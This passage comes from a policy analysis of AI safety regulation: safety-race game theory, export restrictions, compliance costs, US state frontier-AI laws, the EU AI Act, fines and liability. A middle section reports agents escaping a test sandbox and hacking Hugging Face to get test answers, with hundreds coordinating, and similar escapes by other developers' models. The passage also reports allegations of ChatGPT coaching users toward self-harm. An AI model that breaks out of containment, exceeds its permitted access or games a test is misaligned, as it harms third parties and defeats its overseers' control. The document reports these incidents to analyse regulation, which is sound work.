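Tsoy also includes safety floors in a model of a provider and its clients, and finds that the floors never reduce safety. The model differs from Laufer and colleagues' mainly in what happens when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of safety training costs a client the same amount, so clients make up any shortfall until they reach their usual target. The provider can already leave work to them without a rule, so a floor below their target gives it no new opportunity to do so. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist's costs rise steeply, and it fills the gap only because the law requires it to.

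The companies also negotiate at different times. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so clients pay it less if it does less. Laufer and colleagues' developer secures its share of the revenue before starting that work.

Neither paper tests its model on real companies, and which one is more realistic probably depends on the type of harm. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its own cancellation rules, and will do so whether or not the developer helped. A small software firm would find it much harder to stop a frontier model from helping with a cyberattack. It also has less reason to try, because the victims are not its customers.

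This is a reason to cover developers as well as the businesses that use their models. California's and New York's frontier laws largely avoid the problem because they put their main duties on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour separate rules for each sector, which are more vulnerable to it, especially if a regulator sets the minimum standard slightly below existing practice to avoid a fight with the industry.

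### Punishing risks worth taking

A regulator can also be too strict. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two teams for a large prize. Unsafe development is faster and cheaper than safe development, but a team that wins this way may lose everything. The online experiment described earlier used a version of this game.

Han and colleagues use *evolutionary game theory*, in which players in a large population tend to copy whoever is doing better. They calculate which behaviour becomes common, without assuming that teams work out the best strategy. The table shows their results for a short race in which unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast.

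| Chance that unsafe development ends in disaster | What would be best for the teams | What becomes common |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

The lower boundary comes from comparing two safe teams with two unsafe ones. The unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if nothing goes wrong. If they have a one-in-three chance of losing everything, they earn 1.5 × ⅔ = 1 on average, the same as the safe teams. Above that risk, everyone would be better off developing safely, but an unsafe team still beats a safe one to the prize often enough for others to copy it. The danger itself discourages unsafe development only when the risk is above 78%.

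Penalties for unsafe development are therefore useful only in the middle row. In the bottom row teams are careful without them, and in the top row penalties make teams slower and poorer. But when the prize is many years away, steady income matters more than winning, so safe development becomes common and teams may even be more cautious than is good for them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties to the short race. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed. When the penalty slows the rival a lot and the safe team only a little, safe development takes over even in much of the top row, where both teams would have gained by taking the risk. When the safe team loses a lot of speed, unsafe development persists in much of the middle row.

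A regulator would have to know the risk in advance to set the right penalty. It usually learns the risk of a new technology only after many people have adopted it, when the technology is harder to control. The same group's *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) concludes that rewards for safe work are better than penalties while the risk is unknown. A reward that turns out to be unnecessary wastes money but does not stop useful work.

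#### Punishing only broken promises

The 2021 paper proposes a way for the regulator to manage without knowing the risk:

1. Before the race, each team says whether it will commit to safe development. The commitment takes effect only if both agree.
2. A team that refuses may develop unsafely without any penalty.
3. If a team commits and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down.

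When the risk is low, teams refuse to commit and go fast, and nobody punishes them. When it is high, they develop safely anyway. At the lower end of the middle range, the most successful teams keep their commitments to partners that have also committed, punish those that break theirs, and develop unsafely against any team that refuses to commit. A team that refuses therefore cannot take advantage of a careful rival, and it does worse than two teams that commit and keep their word. At the higher end of that range, teams that always develop safely, without any commitment, become the most common.

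*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three arrangements over a range of speeds and risks. Penalising all unsafe development and penalising only broken commitments both reduce unsafe development in the middle range, but only the first suppresses useful risk-taking at low risk.

These models are limited as a guide to AI policy because they count only what the teams gain and lose. A 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the top row because the disaster ruins only the competitors. Suppose each disaster does eight times as much harm to the public as to the team, the same ratio as in the earlier launch example. Unsafe development is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 4%, instead of 33%. The models give a good reason not to penalise a start-up for releasing an unreliable photo editor, but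 they don't support the same freedom for a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

At the lower risks in the middle range, the commitment scheme also depends on careful teams becoming careless when a rival refuses to join. This is an alarming way to enforce safety if bystanders may die. The scheme is also hard to set up in the United States, where two leading developers that signed a mutual commitment to go slower would risk an antitrust suit.

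### Driving customers elsewhere

Even a well-designed rule covers only some of the world's developers. If the rule makes those developers' models expensive or hard to get, customers may switch to less careful developers or download an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

The American restrictions of June 2026 looked like a test of whether a safety rule can leave AI less safe. The government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most powerful models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone because screening every user was too complicated. The Chinese developer Zhipu promptly announced that its most advanced model yet would be open-weight. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Zhipu timed the launch for 5:21, apparently because Anthropic had said it received the order at 5:21 pm. Zhipu's shares surged. Canadian prime minister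 Mark Carney said his country should learn the lesson and diversify.

Some customers drew the same conclusion. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, who said that losing Anthropic's Fable model was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. The article also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June.

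Most of that fall probably came before the restrictions and so can't be blamed on them. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led for the thirtieth week in a row in the week ending 22 November. The run therefore began around the start of May, a month before the government's order.

Price explains more of the switch to Chinese models. In October, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents to process a million *tokens*, or about 750,000 words of English, while OpenAI charged $2 for its GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). The companies in the best-documented cases also switched to save money. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026) describes Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees whose monthly AI bill had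 grown larger than its payroll. In June it replaced Claude with a DeepSeek model as its default and cut the cost of running its product by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its spending on AI.

How far American customers have moved depends heavily on the measure used. The table adds figures from UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

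| What is counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, 2–8 November 2026 | 55% Chinese | 凤凰网 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter by another tracker's count, latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% Chinese, 19% American | UA.News |
| US companies' spending on open models, 2026 | 89% to Chinese developers | 凤凰网 |
| US companies' spending on all models, 2026 | 4% to open models of any origin | 凤凰网 |
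| AI app downloads, third quarter of 2026 | 81% American | UA.News |

The two spending figures come from a survey of nearly 400 American business leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Together they imply that Chinese open models received only about 3.6% of what those companies spent on models. OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the change because the site attracts developers who compare prices, and cheap models process a lot of text for little money.

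This evidence does not show that ordinary safety rules would drive many customers away. If a testing requirement raised OpenAI's price from $2.00 to $2.10, DeepSeek's price of 15 cents would be only slightly more attractive. Withdrawing a model without notice is a much greater burden than testing it. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, told Dawn that relying on a particular frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable" if the model can suddenly disappear. A predictable rule would cause less worry about losing access.

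#### Is the replacement more dangerous?

A switch makes AI less safe only if the new model can do more harm than the old one. Lindy and Coinbase mostly moved routine work, and a company that uses a cheaper model to summarise documents puts few people at risk. Someone planning a cyberattack would prefer the strongest model available. If the government withdraws that model, the attacker has to use a weaker one. Thorbecke wrote in June that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been widening, so the restriction may work as intended for a while.

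The greater danger builds gradually, as customers who leave spend their money with developers outside the rule's reach and help them improve. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell abroad. Fortune (2026) argues that chip controls have had a similar side effect, leading Chinese developers to design unusually efficient models because they couldn't get enough of the best chips. Efficient models are cheaper to run, so more people can use them without supervision.

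A country with a small AI industry has the least control. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce the risk to the world. It adds that doing nothing would leave the government few ways to protect them. A country can avoid part of this problem by applying its rules to every company that sells there, wherever it is based. This removes the advantage of moving abroad but does not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

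Other governments may close some of the gap for their own reasons. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. American companies are also trying to win back developers. Amazon has released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its range. They may test their models more carefully than a foreign rival would, but like Zhipu, they can't recall an open model once it is released.

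The US government could instead ban Chinese open-weight models. In July, nearly 200 American start-ups warned President Trump that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They had an interest in cheap models, but their objection is reasonable because a ban meant to stop customers from escaping one rule could leave small companies dependent on a few large suppliers.

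### Keeping new companies out

Safety rules can also hurt small companies directly, because much of the cost of complying is about the same for companies of any size. Even a small company has to read the law, document its system and perhaps hire an auditor before it sells anything.

The most common estimates are for the European Union's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives the 17% figure, but both papers took it from the same 2021 study. That study appeared three years before the EU adopted the Act, and before negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. Both numbers are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to what a typical company pays.

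Even so, €400,000 would add 20% to the budget of a start-up spending €2 million on its product, but only 0.1% to that of a frontier developer spending €400 million on a model.

Compliance is a minor obstacle for a company that wants to build frontier models. Training one already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Computing hardware accounts for half to two-thirds of development costs. Even without rules, these costs would shut out founders who can't raise that much money, and those who can raise it can also afford lawyers.

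Legislators can protect smaller companies with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends matching a company's duties to its risk and resources. As of January 2025, most thresholds written specifically for AI were based on the computing power used in training, while California's vetoed SB 1047 used the cost of that computing power, starting at $100 million. New York's final law uses annual revenue, starting at $500 million. The start-up with a €2 million budget would have no duties under either dollar threshold.

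The choice of threshold also affects safety. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still fall below New York's revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have covered it because that bill's thresholds were based on training cost and computing power. But such thresholds can become outdated as better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less of both.

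Companies may also try to stay just outside a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a mixture of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Because complying with the AI Act is expensive and the fines for breaking it are heavy, companies have a reason to escape as many of its duties as they can while still obeying its exact wording. A company might, for example, describe or divide up its product so that the strictest requirements don't apply. It would then be spending money on lawyers without making the product any safer.

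A rule that exempts small firms can still raise their costs. A start-up that builds on a frontier model may pay more for it if the developer passes on the expense of testing. If the higher price pushes the start-up towards an unsupervised open model, the exemption has not prevented the harm.

Keeping companies out of the market does not always make AI less safe. In Gan's race model, catastrophe became more likely as the number of developers grew, so a costly rule that discouraged some of them might reduce the danger even if the required tests were useless. But customers would have fewer developers to choose from, and a business with only two possible suppliers cannot easily leave one whose model is unsafe.

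## What do the laws in force require, and do their penalties matter to the companies?

American frontier developers must follow a few laws written with them in mind. California's has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, with separate duties for companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. All four laws leave most safety decisions to the developer, and the largest state fine is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

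### Who has to do what

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on *large frontier developers*, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must:

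1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
2. Publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
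4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too and publish some basic facts about each new model. But the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would not face a fine under the law.

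SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not give them the same protection for talking to an outside evaluator such as METR.

New York's final RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers must also register with the state's new AI office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could close some gaps without a new law.

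Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, the auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The audit covers whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer that followed a weak framework.

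*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Congress could still replace them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would move these rules to the federal level.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cybercrime, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic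 after rogue AI agent hacks*. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
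| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties if the risk is systemic |
| What they publish | Framework and model reports | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency agency for registration | European Commission |
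| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why companies write their own rules

None of the state laws sets a minimum safety standard. A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, but the developer chooses the tests, the threshold for danger and the safeguards. Staff of a California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 prescribed no particular standards.

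Legislators had a practical reason for this approach. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, and a test that was difficult in January may be too easy by June. If California had written a test into law in 2025, companies might still be running it years later. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that the field was changing quickly and that it wanted to use the industry's expertise. It also noted that the major developers already published frameworks. SB 53 added a duty to follow those frameworks and a legal penalty for breaking them.

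The arrangement also lets the government learn, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to spend six weeks testing every model for hacking ability, and another promises to test "as appropriate". The first breaks the law if it stops after five weeks, while the second might have a decent defence even if it stops after two days. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may discourage the vaguest promises, but it doesn't require the methods to be good.

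A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So these laws would not have stopped a change like Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum safety standard. A developer has to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the European Commission can evaluate a model, demand better safeguards or restrict its sale. But the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission and the developer would have to argue about that case by case, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission's staff did with early reactors.

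### Would a fine stop an early launch?

A hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year, or about $192 million a week. In its framework, it promises a final week of safety tests before each release. If it skips them, it can launch a new model a week early, but it violates its framework and, we assume, its EU duties.

If regulators have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the expected cost of a $1 million state fine is $500,000. The largest EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million, with an expected cost of $150 million. A company that gained a full week's revenue by launching early would gain more than the expected fine in both cases.

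It would not gain that much, though. Most customers would have gone on paying for the old model for another week, so only the extra revenue from the new one counts. If the new model raises sales by 20%, the early launch brings in about $38 million. (The profit is smaller still, because the company has to pay for the computing power, but it may also win customers who stay for years.)

| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $300 million fine | Does either outweigh the $38 million gain? |
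|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $30 million | Neither |
| 25% | $250,000 | $75 million | Only the $300 million fine |
| 100% | $1 million | $300 million | Only the $300 million fine |

Under the largest EU fine, a company would expect to lose money by skipping the tests if its chance of getting caught were above about 13%. The state fine is too small to have this effect, because even a company certain to pay it would profit from launching early if the new model raised sales by more than about 0.5%.

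A state could seek a larger total fine by counting several violations. It would need 39 violations at $1 million each to cancel the $38 million gain, or 14 under the higher New York and Illinois fines for repeat violations. The laws do not specify whether skipping a week of tests counts as one violation or seven.

The EU fine is also a weaker deterrent than its maximum suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the 3% limit applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. If the developer earned only $5 billion that year, the fine cannot exceed $150 million, and the company can expect to profit from a violation if the chance of detection is below about 26%. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate to the violation's seriousness and duration, so a first offence lasting a week might cost far less than 3%. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the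 fine.

Real frontier developers may be much richer than the one in the example. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

Small fines can still work when the law is easy to obey. A company has little reason to risk a $1 million fine to avoid publishing a document it has already written. Small fines are less effective at getting a company to report an incident when the report might lead to bad press and an investigation.

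A court order to stop selling the model could cost the developer far more than the fine. If the model adds $38 million a week, a three-month halt would cost about $500 million. Even a 10% chance of such an order has an expected cost of $50 million, which is more than the gain from launching early. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its own framework, but the attorney general can seek court orders under other laws.

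The damage to the company's reputation is harder to estimate. Business customers have not shown much interest in harm to outsiders, but they might care if a developer lied about its tests, because they rely on some of those tests too. If the developer lost 1% of its annual sales as a result, that would be $100 million.

### The agent hacks of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking skills. KQED reported that they ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They were supposed to work in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without internet access.

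According to the Institute for Law & AI, the agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that 700 of the agents that found a shared message board joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had done it.

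Companies other than OpenAI have also lost control of their agents. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape.

#### Why California's law did not apply

OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

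- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

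Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Snow's office evidently thought the last category didn't apply, though one could argue that it did. Amendments to SB 53 in the legislature had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They had also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

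New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. Their shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that companies must report. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development. By then OpenAI needed such measures anyway, so requiring them by law would mostly have raised its competitors' costs. The requests were still sensible and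 would have covered the kind of attack that SB 53 missed.

#### California's lawsuit

Officials in many states tried to use other powers. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and 15 states jointly demanded information about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

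California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He sued under two broader laws instead of SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which harm a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

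The fines he wants are even smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total about $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

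The other remedies are more serious for OpenAI. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. If he wins, a judge will impose the kind of specific safety requirements that the legislature left out of SB 53.

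OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case also shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of getting caught. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. A skipped safety test has no victim to notice it, so the state would probably have to learn about it from an employee or the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office had planned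 since 2025 to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), but those staff would still need the company's records.

#### The Commission's questions

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the attacks before making them public.

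In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

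OpenAI may have trouble relying on the exemption for all of its agents. Only one of the two models in the test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and the released one is harder to describe as pure research. The Commission might also argue that a developer whose agents escape during a test has failed to assess the risks properly, whichever model they run on.

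Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers. A fine would require proof that a company had broken the rules intentionally or negligently. A fine could also increase tension with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

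### Have the laws changed what companies do?

The published frameworks are weak evidence that the laws work, because many developers had published theirs before SB 53 took effect. The law makes it harder for developers to stop publishing them, and a company that ignores its framework now risks a civil penalty as well as embarrassment.

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and California's first anonymous summary is not due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A summary with no incidents might mean that nothing had gone wrong, that companies had not reported their incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the legal definition, as the Hugging Face attack did.

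The early briefings to the Commission are probably the best sign of a law affecting what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic had a legal duty to report serious incidents in Europe, and the possibility of large fines was days away. They might have briefed the Commission anyway out of caution, but they would have had less reason to without the AI Act.

OpenAI changed its safety practices after the attack. It said it was building more isolated test environments and putting stronger controls on its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra after judging that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The pause was to last until security was stronger.

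SB 53 may have contributed to that pause, since it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, including for models it uses only internally. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which gave it plenty of reason to be careful even without the threat of a $1 million fine. Separating the two explanations would require an example of a developer that slowed down because of the law when nothing had recently gone wrong.

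The sponsors of the three state laws do not seem to expect much from them. In their joint September statement, Bores and colleagues wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, though they still wanted governments to act. The clearest case of a government changing a release in 2026 was the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, which federal officials brought about without using any of these laws.

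## Can liability, insurance and private auditors make safety pay?

A $1 million fine for skipping a safety test costs a company the same whether or not a disaster follows, whereas under liability the company pays more if the harm is greater. Insurance, private auditing and subsidies can also tie a company's profits to its level of risk, giving it a financial reason to take more care. All of these tools depend on someone being able to judge the risk, and most people who can do so for frontier models work for the developers.

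### Paying for the harm

Suppose testing a model costs a developer $25 million a week and a serious incident would do $10 billion of damage to other people. The last three columns of the table show the developer's testing costs plus its expected payout, in millions of dollars.

| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Chance of an incident | Total if the developer pays for all harm | Total if victims can prove the cause one time in five | Total if the developer has only $3 billion |
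|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 500 | **100** | 150 |
| 2 | 50 | 3% | 350 | 110 | **140** |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | **300** | 140 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 | 1.6% | 310 | 182 | 198 |
| 8 | 200 | 1.4% | 340 | 228 | 242 |

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes does best by testing for four weeks. Extending testing from two weeks to four costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, while extending it to six costs another $50 million and prevents only $40 million more. Four weeks is also the best choice for society, because the developer now bears the costs that used to fall on others. The court has to work out the damage, but it doesn't need to know how much testing is right.

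This is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts more often apply *negligence*, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court knows that four weeks of testing is reasonable, the developer will test for four weeks under either rule. But under negligence it then pays nothing for harm from the remaining 2% risk, so it has less reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

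Both rules work much less well when victims cannot prove who hurt them. If only one in five can, the developer's expected bill falls by four-fifths, so it saves money by not testing. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up for the cases that never reach it, but few companies could pay $50 billion. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay what it owes. The developer in the last column can lose no more than $3 billion, so it tests for two weeks instead of four.

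OpenAI's valuation rose to over $850 billion by 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. That exceeds the cost of almost any industrial accident on record, but a valuation is not cash, and it would collapse in the kind of disaster where victims needed the money.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. If escaped agents did $5 million of damage, and the same failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion, the court would add $100 million. The developer would pay while it still existed, but a jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, and the experts on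 each side would give it very different numbers.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was unusually easy to trace because OpenAI admitted it. The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to the company that its model had entered several networks "without reasonable controls or oversight", which is close to an accusation of negligence. Congress may make such claims easier to bring. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

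### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Their suits rely on consumer-protection law and public nuisance, as does California's later suit.

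Consumer law largely avoids the hardest question of proof, which is whether the product caused the harm. A family that sues over a suicide has to show that ChatGPT caused it, and OpenAI's lawyers will bring up other problems in the person's life. A state that sues for deception mainly has to show that OpenAI misled people about safety. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that the states complain about ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, so consumer law may also reach engineers' decisions.

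However, the amount OpenAI would pay might have little to do with the harm. Civil penalties depend on how many violations a court counts. The states also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taking away profits deters a company only if it is nearly certain to get caught, because otherwise it can expect to keep some of them. The damages the states are seeking fit the theory best because they depend on the harm, but to win them the states will probably have to prove that OpenAI caused it.

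The outcome of the nuisance claims is hard to predict. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Other drug companies have settled similar claims for billions of dollars.

The states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to ensure that, so an order in those words would amount to a ban, imposed by a state judge in a case about chatbots and teenagers.

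OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "no system is perfect" and that the company had introduced protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. Even if the states win, their cases will mostly show how liability works for harm to a company's own users, who could already partly protect themselves by leaving.

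### When insurance makes companies careful

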